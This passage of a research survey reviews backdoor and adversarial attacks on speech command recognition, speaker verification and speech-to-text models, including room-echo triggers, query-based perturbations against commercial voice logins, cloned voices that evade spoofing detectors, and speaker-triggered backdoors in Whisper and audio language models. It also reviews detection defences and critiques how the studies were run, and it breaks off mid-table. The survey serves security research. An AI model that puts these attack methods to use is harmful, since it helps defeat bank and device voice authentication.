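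The attack worked better on speaker recognition than on command recognition. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the speaker models being more powerful, but the length of the recordings could also explain it. Command clips last one second, which cuts off much of the echo after the word, while the speaker recordings last at least three seconds.

An echo is harder for a model to learn than an ultrasonic tone. TrojanRoom worked well only with at least 6% of the training recordings altered for BC-ResNet and 5% for ECAPA-TDNN. For the ten-command data, 6% is roughly 1,850 clips, compared with the 80 that Koffas and colleagues altered for the ultrasonic tone.

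### Would anyone hear the trigger?

Chen and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to pick out altered recordings by ear. The volunteers flagged 22% of the recordings with echo, 50% of those with the 21 kHz tone, 77% of those with the 1 kHz tone and 87% of those with background noise.

The result for the 21 kHz tone is odd, because people should not be able to hear it. Koffas and colleagues mention a faint click when the tone starts, which the volunteers may have heard. The volunteers may also have guessed, since 15 of the 20 recordings they judged were altered. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers flagged clean recordings, so it is unclear whether the 22% for echo is higher than the false alarm rate.

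### Other rooms, furniture and live speakers

To find out how specific the trigger is, Chen and colleagues measured five more rooms, each similar in size and materials to one of the first five. They simulated speech in all ten rooms and tested every model with every room's echo.

| Where the speech came from | Attack success, commands | Attack success, speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The room used in training | 89–98% | 93–100% |
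| Its similar counterpart | 37–69% | 42–92% |
| Any other room | at most 43% | at most 42% |

The models had therefore learned something about the particular room, which the pilot could not show, but they had learned it imperfectly. The backdoor still worked 40% of the time in an unrelated room, so people who have never heard of it could activate it by accident if their voice or word belongs to the class it responds to.

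Rearranging the desks and chairs greatly reduced the attack's success rate, but adding or removing chairs made little difference. People walking around the room lowered the success rate slightly. Position mattered less, and the attack generally worked at distances of more than five metres. It was somewhat weaker close to the microphone, where the direct voice drowns out the echo.

All these results come from recordings. In a live test, five volunteers spoke to the systems from 1.5 metres away, and the attack's average success rate ranged from 43% to 95% for command recognition and from 86% to 100% for speaker recognition. The headline figure of over 92% for commands therefore overstates the attack's success for at least some combinations of person and model.

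The speaker models identified the volunteers as the target even though none of their voices were in the training data. This suggests that the backdoor responded to unfamiliar voices in general, not just the attacker's. That makes the attack easier to use but also easier to discover, because an ordinary visitor could trigger it.

### Defences against TrojanRoom

Chen and colleagues tested two liveness detectors. On a standard test of replayed speech, the detectors had equal error rates of 19.2% and 12.7%. On the task of separating the volunteers' attack recordings from their ordinary ones, the rates rose to 42.3% and 39.4%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. This is as expected, because liveness detectors are designed to tell live speech from replayed speech, and both kinds of recording came from live people.

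Filters were not much more effective. When Chen and colleagues narrowed the audio's frequency range, the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time against command recognition and 99% against speaker recognition. Lower sampling rates and coarser rounding weakened the attack but also made the models less accurate on ordinary speech. Reducing the sound to mel features and rebuilding it lowered the success rate against command recognition to 73%.

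Three further defences examine the model or its training data:

- **Fine-pruning** removes the parts of a network that are least active on clean recordings and then trains the rest a little more. The backdoor survived until almost nothing was left, apparently because the network used the same parts for the trigger and for ordinary speech.
- **Spectral signatures** discards the 15% of training recordings whose internal representations look most unusual. It removed 1.2% of the altered command clips and 18.9% of the altered speaker recordings. Discarding 15% at random would have removed about 15% of both, so for commands the method was worse than chance.
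- **Neural Cleanse** searches for a small change that moves any recording to a given label. A backdoor should make such a change unusually small. The method gave the backdoored BC-ResNet an anomaly score of 1.94, compared with 1.31 for an untampered model, but raises the alarm only at 2. The search considers only added sounds, and it did not identify the correct pair of labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested echo cancellation, which could remove the trigger. But it greatly reduced accuracy when legitimate users also spoke from a distance, and it needs an echo-free copy of the speech, which a device listening to a room does not have.

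### SpeechGuard: detecting and removing added sounds

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) describes a defence that checks each recording while the system is running. The paper comes from a 2024 conference, but the manuscript only appeared online in July 2026.

The first stage adapts STRIP, an existing detector for images. It mixes the incoming clip with 100 other sounds, each 10 decibels quieter than the clip, and examines how certain the model remains. An ordinary "yes" becomes ambiguous in some of the mixtures, while a trigger keeps forcing the same answer. Xin and Lv measure this with the average entropy of the model's output over the N mixtures:

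H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙ,ᵢ · log₂ pₙ,ᵢ

Here pₙ,ᵢ is the probability of label i for mixture n. H is 1 if the model always splits its probability equally between two labels, and about 0.08 if it always gives one label 99% and the other 1%. A clip whose entropy is below a set threshold counts as an attack.

The second stage tries to recover the original word. A network takes the clip's frequencies over time and produces a mask that silences the points where the trigger is louder than the speech. Xin and Lv trained this network on 100 attack clips that the first stage had detected, so a newly installed system could detect attacks but not yet repair the clips.

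The paper tested two models on spoken commands and digits, with three triggers: random noise, environmental noise such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz tone. It calls the tone ultrasonic, but 6 kHz is well within human hearing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean clips, the detector missed 0% to 10% of attack clips. The mask reduced the attack success rate from about 98% or more to below 10% in every test.

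The repair worked best when the trigger occupied few frequencies. In command recognition, the models recognised about 95% of the repaired clips that had contained the tone, but only 61% of those that had contained random noise, which covers much of the same range as speech. Repairing clean clips by mistake also reduced accuracy, by 32 to 36 percentage points for commands when the system used the mask for random noise.

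Xin and Lv did not test an echo. An echo would probably defeat the second stage, because it consists of the speech itself and falls on the same frequencies, so no mask can remove the echo without also removing the speech.

### STEP: testing how easily a label changes

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that does cover echo triggers. Several members of the team also designed TrojanRoom. The detector needs only the model's final label for each query, which is all that many commercial services provide.

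STEP alters the incoming recording in two ways and counts how often the label changes. First, it mixes the recording with other speech, as STRIP does. This should often change the label of an ordinary recording, but rarely the label of one with a strong added trigger. Second, it changes the acoustic conditions in 11 ways, for instance by adding noise or echo, removing echo or changing the speed. An ordinary recording should usually keep its label, because the words and the voice remain recognisable. These changes may stop a delicate trigger from working, in which case the label changes.

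Wang and colleagues train an anomaly detector for each of the two tests, using only clean recordings. They combine the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech. If the variances are 0.04 for the acoustic changes and 0.01 for the mixing, the weights are 20% and 80%. The whole check takes 26 extra queries per recording.

They reproduced seven attacks on an x-vector network that identifies 251 LibriSpeech speakers. The table gives equal error rates, at which the share of clean recordings flagged equals the share of attacks missed.

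| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| High-frequency tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Environmental sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Altered spectrum (PBSM) | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Audio effect (JingleBack) | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Emotional tone of voice (EmoBack) | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

Mixing a recording with other speech is enough to detect added sounds but not an echo. On TrojanRoom, STEP's mixing test alone had an equal error rate of 43.9%, close to guessing, while its test using only acoustic changes had a rate of 6.6%. SpeechGuard's first stage also relies on mixing, so it would probably miss many echo attacks.

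The method also worked on other models with the same settings. With ECAPA-TDNN in place of the x-vector network, the average equal error rate was 3.6%. For command recognition, it was 4.4% with an x-vector network but 10.6% and 11.7% with two other designs. Wang and colleagues also tested Zhai and colleagues' attack on a speaker verifier with enrollment and a threshold, and the rate was 1.2%.

An error rate of 7.5% is still high for a product. At that setting, a device that receives 100 genuine requests a day would flag seven or eight of them. Wang and colleagues do not report how many attacks STEP would miss at a threshold that flagged fewer genuine requests.

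A physical test used attack recordings played in a meeting room and captured on three phones. About 175 of the 180 recordings fooled the model, and STEP detected all of those. Every recording contained a trigger, so the test does not measure false alarms. False alarms matter particularly for an echo detector because legitimate users also speak in rooms with echo, but the clean recordings in the main test were audiobook readings.

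Wang and colleagues did not test STEP against an attacker who knows about it. They think a trigger robust enough to survive the acoustic changes would probably also dominate when mixed with other speech, so the mixing test would expose it.

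## Attacks on commercial speaker verification

Most of the attacks described so far worked on models that the researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. A bank's voice login adds obstacles that such tests leave out.

### What a service adds

*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner) lists the conditions an attacker would face at a bank. The model is secret, and the service answers only "accept" or "reject", so the attacker sees neither the score nor the threshold. The service expects a reply within seconds and blocks the account after a few failed attempts. It may also ask the caller to repeat a random phrase, which makes a recording of an earlier call useless.

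In its strictest form, the login has three checks, and a caller must pass all of them:

access = (the voice matches the account) and (the speech comes from a person) and (the words match the prompt)

The second check is a spoofing countermeasure, a classifier trained to tell human speech from synthetic or replayed speech. The third check uses a speech-to-text system. If an attack passed each check 80% of the time, and the results were independent, it would pass all three about 51% of the time.

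The limited frequency range and distortion of a telephone line could also destroy part of a carefully computed noise.

Some companies sell speaker recognition to developers, who submit sound files and get results back. These services are easier to study than a bank's system, but they also have limits. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese company Jingdong accepted at most 500 queries a day and charged 500 yuan per 1,000. At those rates, an attack that needed 2,500 queries to prepare one recording would take five days and cost 1,250 yuan. A bank that locked the account after three failures would stop such an attack almost immediately.

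### FakeBob and the hidden threshold

In open-set identification and verification, FakeBob, the attack in *Who is Real Bob?*, has to reach a score threshold that the attacker doesn't know, so Chen and colleagues estimate the threshold first. They raise the score of an impostor's recording in small steps until the system accepts the recording. The score at that point is at least as high as the threshold, and usually only slightly higher. On an i-vector system with thresholds from 1.45 to 1.84, the estimates were 0.02 to 0.03 too high.

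FakeBob then tests small random noises to find which changes to the sound will raise the score. If a noise raises the score and its exact opposite lowers it, the attack moves the recording towards that noise. Each step takes 50 queries. The table gives the average number of queries per recording for two open-source systems, one using i-vectors and the other an older Gaussian mixture model.

| Task | Queries, i-vector | Queries, Gaussian mixture | Attack success, both systems |
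|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | 6,200 | 2,000 | 99% |
| Open-set identification | 4,300 | 1,900 | 99% |
| Verification | 4,200 | 1,950 | 99% |

The threshold made little difference to the success rate, but the choice of target affected the number of queries needed. In open-set identification with i-vectors, an attack took about 1,600 queries when the two speakers were of the same sex and 7,000 when they were not.

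Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so leniently that about 10% of ordinary impostors would get in, which no bank would accept. They report similar results at the equal error rate, but a bank would probably set a stricter threshold than that too.

### FakeBob against two commercial services

TalentedSoft, a Chinese service, returned scores, so FakeBob could attack it directly. Microsoft Azure returned only a decision and a rough confidence level, so Chen and colleagues computed the noise on their own Gaussian mixture system and hoped it would transfer to Azure.

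| Service and task | Recordings that worked |
|---|---|
| TalentedSoft, verification | 100 of 100 |
| Azure, open-set identification | 26 of 100 |
| Azure, open-set identification, louder noise | 34 of 100 |
| Azure, verification with a set phrase | 1 of 200 |

TalentedSoft had false acceptance and false rejection rates of only 0.15% on ordinary speech, but it was still vulnerable to an attacker who could see its scores and send about 2,500 queries per recording.

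Azure's verifier rejected 190 of the 200 attack recordings as too noisy to evaluate. Chen and colleagues leave these out and report one success among the remaining ten. For a bank, a rejected recording is a failed attack, so the more useful success rate is one in 200, or 0.5%. The abstract's claim of 99% success on "both open-source and commercial systems" holds for TalentedSoft but not for Azure.

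Chen and colleagues also played attack recordings from a loudspeaker one metre from a phone and sent the phone's recordings to Azure's identification service. The attack succeeded 70% of the time, but they tested only recordings that had already fooled Azure when sent directly as files. If 26% of new recordings work as files and 70% of those still work after playback, about 18% would work over the air.

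The noise had to be much louder for the attacks to work after playback or transfer. It had less than 0.1% of the speech's power in the attacks on the open-source systems, compared with about 21% in the first Azure identification test and 60% in the second. In a listening test, participants reported noise in 85% of their judgements of recordings that worked over the air, compared with 11% for clean speech. Lan and colleagues also say that FakeBob takes several minutes per recording, which limits its practical use.

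### Attacks that send no queries in advance

QFA2SR is an attack designed for services that hide their scores. The attacker uses several open models at once to compute a noise, while simulating echo, background noise and other distortions. A noise that fools all of these models may also fool one the attacker has never seen.

The table compares QFA2SR with FakeBob when the attacker could not query the service beforehand. In the first two columns of results, the attacker had the recordings that the service used for enrollment. In the last column, the attacker had other recordings of the same people, which is more realistic.

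| Service, open-set identification | FakeBob | QFA2SR | QFA2SR, other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 4.2% | 89.6% | 82.8% |
| TalentedSoft | 5.0% | 40.1% | 27.4% |
| iFlytek | 0% | 46.1% | 39.5% |

In the earlier study, FakeBob fooled TalentedSoft's verifier every time when it had access to the scores. Its 5% success rate here comes from a different task, but the size of the drop suggests that the attack depended heavily on the scores. FakeBob also did worse on Azure than in the earlier study, probably in part because the new test allowed less noise. SirenAttack succeeded in about 2% of attempts or fewer on all three services.

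Chen and colleagues found that under 6% of attacks transferred to most targets, even when the two systems had the same architecture, training data, features and scoring method. An attack's high success on one open model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a commercial one. Attacks designed for transfer, such as QFA2SR, can do much better, although QFA2SR's success rate still varied from 27% to 83% between services.

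QFA2SR fooled Google Assistant in 60% of attempts, Apple's Siri in 46% and Alibaba's TMall Genie in 70% when played over the air. Kassis and Hengartner point out that Siri and Google Assistant had no spoofing countermeasures, so the results cannot be applied to a bank that uses such countermeasures.

Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all seven companies. iFlytek rated the problem a moderate risk and paid a reward of 1,000 yuan, and TalentedSoft said it would plan a fix. The percentages date from that time, and some of the services may have changed since.

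### MASTERKEY and its claim about earlier attacks

MASTERKEY, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), is a backdoor attack meant to make a speaker verifier match a single three-second trigger to everyone who enrolls, including people whose voices the attacker has never heard. The trigger is synthetic speech whose embedding is close to the average of many speakers' embeddings.

Guo and colleagues argue that all earlier attacks fail against commercial services under five real-world conditions. They include FakeBob in their comparison, and the experiments in the FakeBob paper can be used to check their claim about it.

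| Condition | Guo and colleagues on FakeBob | FakeBob's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No recordings of the victim | Met | Met on TalentedSoft; the Azure attacks used recordings of the victims |
| Victim not in a public dataset | Not met | Mostly public datasets; two recruited speakers on Azure, with 1 success in 200 |
| Unknown model | Not met | 100% on TalentedSoft, which revealed scores |
| Little time | Met | The recording lasts seconds, but preparing it takes thousands of queries |
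| Changing sound conditions | Not met | Several distances and background noises, but no telephone |

FakeBob clearly does not meet all five conditions at once. But Guo and colleagues are too strict about the unknown model, since Chen and colleagues knew nothing about TalentedSoft's internal design. Guo and colleagues are arguably too generous about time, because a bank would never allow thousands of queries. If their claim means that no earlier attack had fooled a commercial service, the attack on TalentedSoft disproves it. The comparison also omits QFA2SR, which appeared a few months earlier, although that attack needs recordings of the victim.

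MASTERKEY did not attack a commercial service either. Guo and colleagues further trained six open models on data containing the trigger. With the main training method, when the trigger made up 15% of each speaker's data, the models accepted it as a match for 72% to 100% of 310 enrolled people. The attack therefore assumes that a company will train its verifier using data or a model supplied by the attacker.

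Before any tampering, two models already accepted the trigger for more than half of the enrolled people, including 64.1% for ECAPA-TDNN. Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a match for every model, while a real service would choose a threshold for its own model. Some of the measured success may therefore come from a lenient threshold. The tampering also raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate from 5.6% to 9.6%, which a developer might notice.

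In the telephone test, Guo and colleagues called another phone, played the trigger and assumed that the verifier was at the receiving end. They report a success rate of 80% in one place and an average of over 60% in another. The test suggests that the trigger can still work over a phone line, but it did not limit attempts or include a spoofing countermeasure.

They also propose a defence that removes the recordings whose embeddings are nearest the average, because the triggers lie close to the average voice. In a set of 2,550 recordings that included 50 triggers, this defence caught every trigger and removed no ordinary speech. They do not report testing it against an attacker who moves the trigger away from the average.

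### DUAP: one noise for words and voices

A voice assistant may need to understand a command and recognise its owner before it acts. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, computed one noise to attack both speech-to-text and speaker recognition. They found that the changes that most affected one system were almost unrelated to those that most affected the other, so one noise could target both without much interference.

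| System attacked | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent speech-to-text | At least half the characters wrong | 84.0% |
| Alibaba speech-to-text | At least half the characters wrong | 84.2% |
| iFlytek speech-to-text | At least half the characters wrong | 60.0% |
| Six research speaker recognisers | The chosen person named | 99.9% or more |

The commercial results are all for speech-to-text. The speaker recognisers were research models that matched every voice to one of 81 enrolled people, with no option to reject it. Three of them were not used to compute the noise, so the result is good evidence of transfer between research models. It doesn't show whether the noise would pass a threshold or fool a commercial speaker recogniser.

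DUAP's noise makes the speaker recogniser identify the speaker as the chosen person, but it also garbles the words, so an assistant would have no clear command to carry out. The attack could stop an assistant from carrying out its owner's commands. To control the assistant, an attacker would also need the noise to produce a chosen command, which the reported success rates do not measure.

The noise would also be easy to notice. The signal-to-noise ratio was −7 decibels, so the noise had about five times the power of the speech. Software that estimates sound quality gave the result 1.6 out of 5. Sun and colleagues describe the quality as high, but only in comparison with other attacks on speech-to-text, some of which were even louder. They report no tests through a loudspeaker or over a telephone.

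DUAP's comparison also tests the one-second noises of Xie and colleagues on newer models. A version computed on ECAPA-TDNN fooled that network 73% of the time, but it fooled the x-vector network only 1.3% of the time and never fooled HuBERT, a network trained first on unlabelled speech.

### Cloned voices and spoofing detectors

A cloned voice is synthetic speech meant to sound like a particular person, to people as well as machines. Computed noise, by contrast, leaves the attacker's voice sounding much the same. To clone a voice, the attacker needs recordings of the victim but doesn't need scores from the verifier or any knowledge of it.

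QFA2SR compared computed noise with a voice-cloning tool on verification with set phrases. On Azure and Jingdong, the noise succeeded 26 to 52 percentage points more often. Chen and colleagues attribute the clones' lower success to poor sound quality. They used only one cloning tool, and cloning has improved since, so this ranking may no longer hold. When 126 listeners compared the attack recordings with the victim's real voice, they judged 39% of the clones and 20% of the recordings with computed noise to be the same person.

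Spoofing countermeasures exist mainly to catch clones and replayed recordings. According to *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021), researchers have compared them since 2015 in the ASVspoof competitions. The paper argues that countermeasures can catch fakes that human listeners miss. It also recommends testing a countermeasure together with the verifier it protects. If a countermeasure misses 10% of clones, the harm depends on how many of those clones the verifier would accept.

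Kassis and Hengartner tested the complete login, including 14 countermeasures, five speaker verifiers and two commercial speech-to-text systems. They altered cloned speech to remove signs of synthesis that countermeasures look for, while preserving the voice and the words. The attacker needed no practice queries and took about four seconds per attempt, so the method suits an attack on a bank much better than FakeBob does.

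The attack succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts against the weaker systems. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a success rate against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, of 10% for a single attempt and over 40% in less than 30 seconds.

If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would get in 27% of the time with three attempts and 47% of the time with six. The attempts are probably not independent, since a poor clone may fail repeatedly for the same reason, but a bank that allows three attempts instead of six should still be noticeably safer.

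### Voice logins and real fraud

Banks had widely adopted voice login by the time of these studies. Guo and colleagues list HSBC, Chase and three other US institutions, and Kassis and Hengartner mention Citibank and First Direct. None of the experiments attacked a customer's account at any of these institutions.

According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), independent security auditors have got past banks' voice logins with speech from readily available cloning tools. These were authorised tests, so they show that the weakness exists but not how often criminals exploit it. The survey adds that many services rely on countermeasures that struggle to keep up with new speech synthesis methods.

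A stricter voice check locks out more genuine customers, because illness, stress or a bad line can change how they sound. According to the survey, these customers usually fall back on a PIN, security questions or a conversation with an agent, which brings back the weaknesses that voice login was supposed to remove. Hengartner recommends that companies relying on voice alone add other or stronger forms of authentication.

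None of these results documents a fraud in which a criminal used a computed perturbation. The studies of FakeBob, QFA2SR, MASTERKEY and DUAP are experiments that did not look for fraud cases, so they cannot rule out such fraud. In IT Brew's *university of waterloo team breaks voice authentication systems* (2023), Kassis described his work as preventative and expected to hear of such attacks "in the real world" later. His method is also hard to separate from voice cloning, because it starts with a cloned voice and then alters it to fool a detector. A criminal who already had a convincing clone would have a reason to make such changes only if the bank's countermeasure kept rejecting it.

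## Why attack studies choose these two systems

*TrojanRoom*, by Chen and colleagues, covers speech command recognition and speaker recognition under one heading, "Intelligent audio systems", much as *AdvPulse* did four years earlier. Researchers could have paired other tasks, such as music classification and full transcription, but they prefer this pair for mostly practical reasons. Some of those reasons have weakened as larger speech models have become easier to adapt.

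### Counting successes

When a model returns one label from a fixed list, researchers can tell whether an attack worked with a single comparison. Wang and colleagues call audio classification "the dominant setting in existing audio backdoor literature", and their detector, STEP, checks only whether the label changed. The same procedure therefore works for commands, speaker names and a verifier's accept-or-reject decision. To extend it to transcripts, they would have to measure how similar two texts are.

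Such a measure can misclassify attacks. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if at least half the characters were wrong. Changing "turn off the light" to "turn on the light" would count as a failure because only two of 18 characters change, even though the light would stay on. A string of random letters would count as a success, but no device would act on it.

Even with labels, researchers can count results in different ways. Koffas and colleagues included clips of the target word, while Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) left out the target speaker's own recordings in *GDBACK*, a study of a backdoor in speaker identification. This choice matters when there are ten commands but hardly at all when there are 251 speakers.

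### Public data and models

Anyone can download the usual datasets and networks, so researchers can compare a new attack with older ones. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used Speech Commands in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* and noted that other studies had used it as a benchmark. Their triggers were the everyday sounds of rain, a whistle and a bird call. When they altered 5% of the training clips, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on ten commands.

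Convenience probably also explains why so many attack studies use exactly 251 speakers, the number in LibriSpeech's 100-hour training set. Xiong and colleagues then picked the same number from VoxCeleb1.

Results on the same dataset are not always comparable. The 21 kHz tone of Koffas and colleagues worked almost every time because they had converted Speech Commands to a higher sampling rate. When Xin and colleagues tried such a tone on the same dataset, it worked 14.6% of the time on one network and 2.5% on another. They attribute these low rates to a sampling rate of 16 kHz. Wang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for an "inaudible" high-frequency tone on LibriSpeech, which is also sampled at 16 kHz, so their models probably learned a lower, audible tone.

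### Training many models

Researchers studying backdoors have to train a new model for every trigger they test. Xiong and colleagues compared seven attacks and an untampered baseline on three networks and two datasets, which required 48 trained models. They trained more to vary the share of altered recordings, the target speaker and the trigger's settings. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the model, so this reason for choosing the two systems applies mainly to backdoor studies.

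Keyword spotters take less data and computing power to train than modern speech-to-text models, according to *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024). They need recordings only of the words they detect, and they can have thousands of parameters rather than millions. Bartolini and colleagues attacked Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and chose its smallest version because the larger ones need more powerful hardware.

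The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters. That is more than 4,000 times as many as BC-ResNet-1, the smallest of Qualcomm's command recognisers, but less than three times as many as the speaker recogniser ECAPA-TDNN. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to choose command recognition and a weaker one to choose speaker recognition. Researchers can also fine-tune an existing speech-to-text model, which means training it a little further on new data. Bartolini and colleagues did this with 1,700 recordings, whereas Whisper was originally trained on over half a million hours of speech.

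### Words and voices as a test of generality

A command recogniser should respond to the words and ignore the voice, while a speaker recogniser should do the opposite. An attack that works on both presumably does not depend on a quirk of either task.

Sun and colleagues make a version of this argument with speech-to-text instead of command recognition. They compared the two systems' gradients, which show how to change each sample of the noise to bring an attack closer to its goal. The cosine between the gradients was near zero, which led them to find that one noise can attack both systems without much interference. They also took it as evidence that the systems rely on largely separate information.

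The cosine is weak evidence for that, because almost any two unrelated lists of 16,000 numbers, the length of a one-second recording, would also have a cosine near zero. For two random lists, it is typically within 0.01 of zero.

Their comparison with earlier attacks has a similar weakness. One noise designed to change transcripts never made any of six speaker recognisers name the chosen person, but it was not designed to do so, and it may have made them name somebody else. A noise aimed at the words can evidently disturb voice recognition too. When Sun and colleagues removed the speaker goal from their own method, the recognisers still named the chosen person 25.9% of the time, compared with about 1% expected by chance among 81 people.

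The two systems also tend to share parts. Du and colleagues used the same network designs for both tasks in SirenAttack, and Wang and colleagues trained an x-vector network to recognise commands. If both models take mel features as input, an attack that exploits those features may work on both for the same reason, so the second success would add much less evidence than the first.

One remedy is to include a network that skips the shared stage, as Xiong and colleagues did for speaker identification. They used RawNet3, which takes the raw waveform, alongside two networks that use spectral features. Their trigger is a filter that leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. The filter's formula gives a delay of about 12 milliseconds near 4 kHz but only about 0.15 milliseconds at 1 kHz. Mel features discard the phase within each frame, but a 12-millisecond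 delay still changes them because it moves the energy by about one frame.

| Network | Input | Attack success, LibriSpeech | Attack success, VoxCeleb1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | Spectral features | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| X-vector | Spectral features | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| RawNet3 | Raw waveform | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The attack worked about equally well with and without the usual features, so it does not depend on them. This is better evidence that the attack generalizes than a test on a second task with the same front end would have been, although it covers only speaker recognition.

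### What the two systems protect

Researchers also point to the harm an attack could do. Wang and colleagues mention voice checks in banking and voice control in cars, and Xin and Lv mention spoken commands to self-driving vehicles. These are good reasons to study the tasks, but the models in the experiments rarely resemble the systems used in banks or cars. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security systems mostly perform open-set verification, but in their main test, the model identifies which of 251 audiobook readers is speaking.

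An attack on speaker identification has to be adapted to work on verification. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes a backdoor with several triggers, each tied to a different speaker in the training data. To attack verification, the researchers used the closest training speakers as the targets.

The second dataset in *Natural Backdoor Attacks* contains the sounds of people eating 20 kinds of food and has nothing to do with security. The everyday triggers worked on it at least 96.8% of the time. Availability is a more likely reason for choosing this dataset than security, and it probably explains more of the choices in this field than readers would gather from the papers' introductions.

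### Recent studies compared

The table compares four studies from 2026 with *Natural Backdoor Attacks*, a 2023 book chapter whose manuscript appeared online in 2026. One of the four, *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues), describes a backdoor that responds to one person's ordinary voice.

| Study | Task | Data | Possible answers | Models | Sound conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, attack | Speaker identification | LibriSpeech, VoxCeleb1 | 251 speakers in each | X-vector, ECAPA-TDNN, RawNet3 | Played over the air |
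| Wang and colleagues, defence | Speaker and command recognition | LibriSpeech, Speech Commands | 251 speakers, 12 command classes | X-vector, ECAPA-TDNN, two smaller networks | 180 recordings played over the air |
| Sun and colleagues, attack | Speaker identification and speech-to-text | VCTK, LibriSpeech | 81 speakers, any text | Six speaker models, five speech-to-text systems | Files only |
| Krčo and colleagues, attack | Speech-to-text and audio language models | VoxCeleb2, LibriSpeech | Any text | Whisper, Parakeet, Qwen-Omni | Acoustically degraded recordings |
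| Xin and colleagues (2023), attack | Command recognition and eating sounds | Speech Commands, Eating Sound Collection | 10 commands, 20 foods | Convolutional and recurrent networks | Voices recorded with real cicadas |

Classifiers are still common targets. *SPBA* (2025) and *DRL-CLBA* (2026) both present backdoors in speech classification and cite Speech Commands and VoxCeleb. *DRL-CLBA* describes a clean-label attack, in which the altered recordings keep their correct labels so that a person checking the data finds no mismatch. Xin and colleagues had also tried a clean-label attack. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on one network with about 1,000 altered clips (5% of the data), but required more on a second network.

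Playback tests have become more common but remain small. The STEP study used 180 recordings, only ten for each combination of attack, task and phone. Nearly all of them still fooled the model, but other attacks fail much more often when played aloud. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes an attack on speaker verification that succeeded 98% of the time in digital tests and 50% over the air. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) treats playback as a separate problem, because some verifiers accept sound only through a microphone.

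### Clean recordings and controlled experiments

A laboratory system is easier to attack than a product because it chooses from a short list of answers and lacks a product's safeguards. Testing on clean recordings can also hide how fragile the recogniser is even without an attack. Xiong and colleagues added echo and noise to the test recordings for their backdoored ECAPA-TDNN.

| Condition | Correct on ordinary speech | Attack success |
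|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Echo fading in 0.2 seconds | 83.2% | 96.2% |
| Echo fading in 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 89.6% |
| Background music, 5 decibels quieter than the voice | 28.7% | 97.0% |

The smallest room in the TrojanRoom study has a reverberation time slightly longer than half a second. In such a room, this recogniser would name the wrong person almost half the time even without an attack. The backdoor still works despite echo, but nobody would rely on the recogniser there.

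The same problem affects their test of defences. Filtering out frequencies above 3.4 kHz should weaken a trigger centred on 4 kHz, but the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell to 13.6%. The filter may have pushed recordings towards the target label whether or not they contained the trigger.

Simple targets are useful mainly because researchers can change one thing at a time. If an attack on a finished product fails, the cause could be the microphone, the trigger detector, the voice check or the speech-to-text system. Xiong and colleagues used their own model, which let them measure effects that would be very hard to isolate in a bank's login. They tested the altered phase of the frequencies separately from their altered strength. Over a whole recording, the phase determines when each frequency arrives. With only the phase altered, the model's output was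 the target speaker 99.8% of the time. With only the strength altered, the rate was 0.3%, about the same as for untouched speech. Moving the filter by 500 Hz reduced the attack's success from 98.7% to 1.5% or less.

Even with a simple target, results are hard to interpret if the experiment changes several things together. Wang and colleagues tested an existing detector called SCALE-UP, which makes a recording louder and checks whether the label stays the same. On their x-vector network, it did no better than guessing. On a speaker verifier, it rated an attack recording as more suspicious than a clean one more than 98% of the time.

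Wang and colleagues explain that the x-vector system adjusts every recording to the same level, which cancels the change in loudness, while the verifier makes no such adjustment. The explanation is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their networks, their training data and the attacks used on them. Wang and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by switching off only the level adjustment in the x-vector system.

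### Whisper and audio language models as targets

Whisper can output any sentence, so a backdoor in it can link one trigger to a whole phrase. Bartolini and colleagues give the example of "move forward and stop". A backdoor in a keyword spotter would need to handle "forward" and "stop" separately. They imagined a robotic vehicle in a laboratory and had seven people record 100 instructions for it. They used everyday sounds as triggers, which a voice activity detector, a tool that separates speech from other sound, could remove with varying success.

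That defence would not help against the backdoor of Krčo and colleagues, because the trigger is the speech itself. Their attacker can tamper with the model during fine-tuning but cannot access the sound it later receives. The model produces the attacker's text when the chosen person speaks, and should transcribe anyone else normally.

Krčo and colleagues found that the internal representations of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, contain enough information about the speaker to support the attack, even though such models are trained to write the same words whoever says them. This is another reason to doubt that recognizing words and recognizing voices are independent tasks, especially in large models that learn their own representations of sound.

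In the main test, the target was an actress, and the attacker had two minutes of her real speech plus cloned speech. The table shows how often the model replaced a transcript with the attacker's sentence. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. FLEURS is a speech collection not used to train the attack.

| Model | Target's recordings replaced | Other VoxCeleb2 speakers' recordings replaced | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
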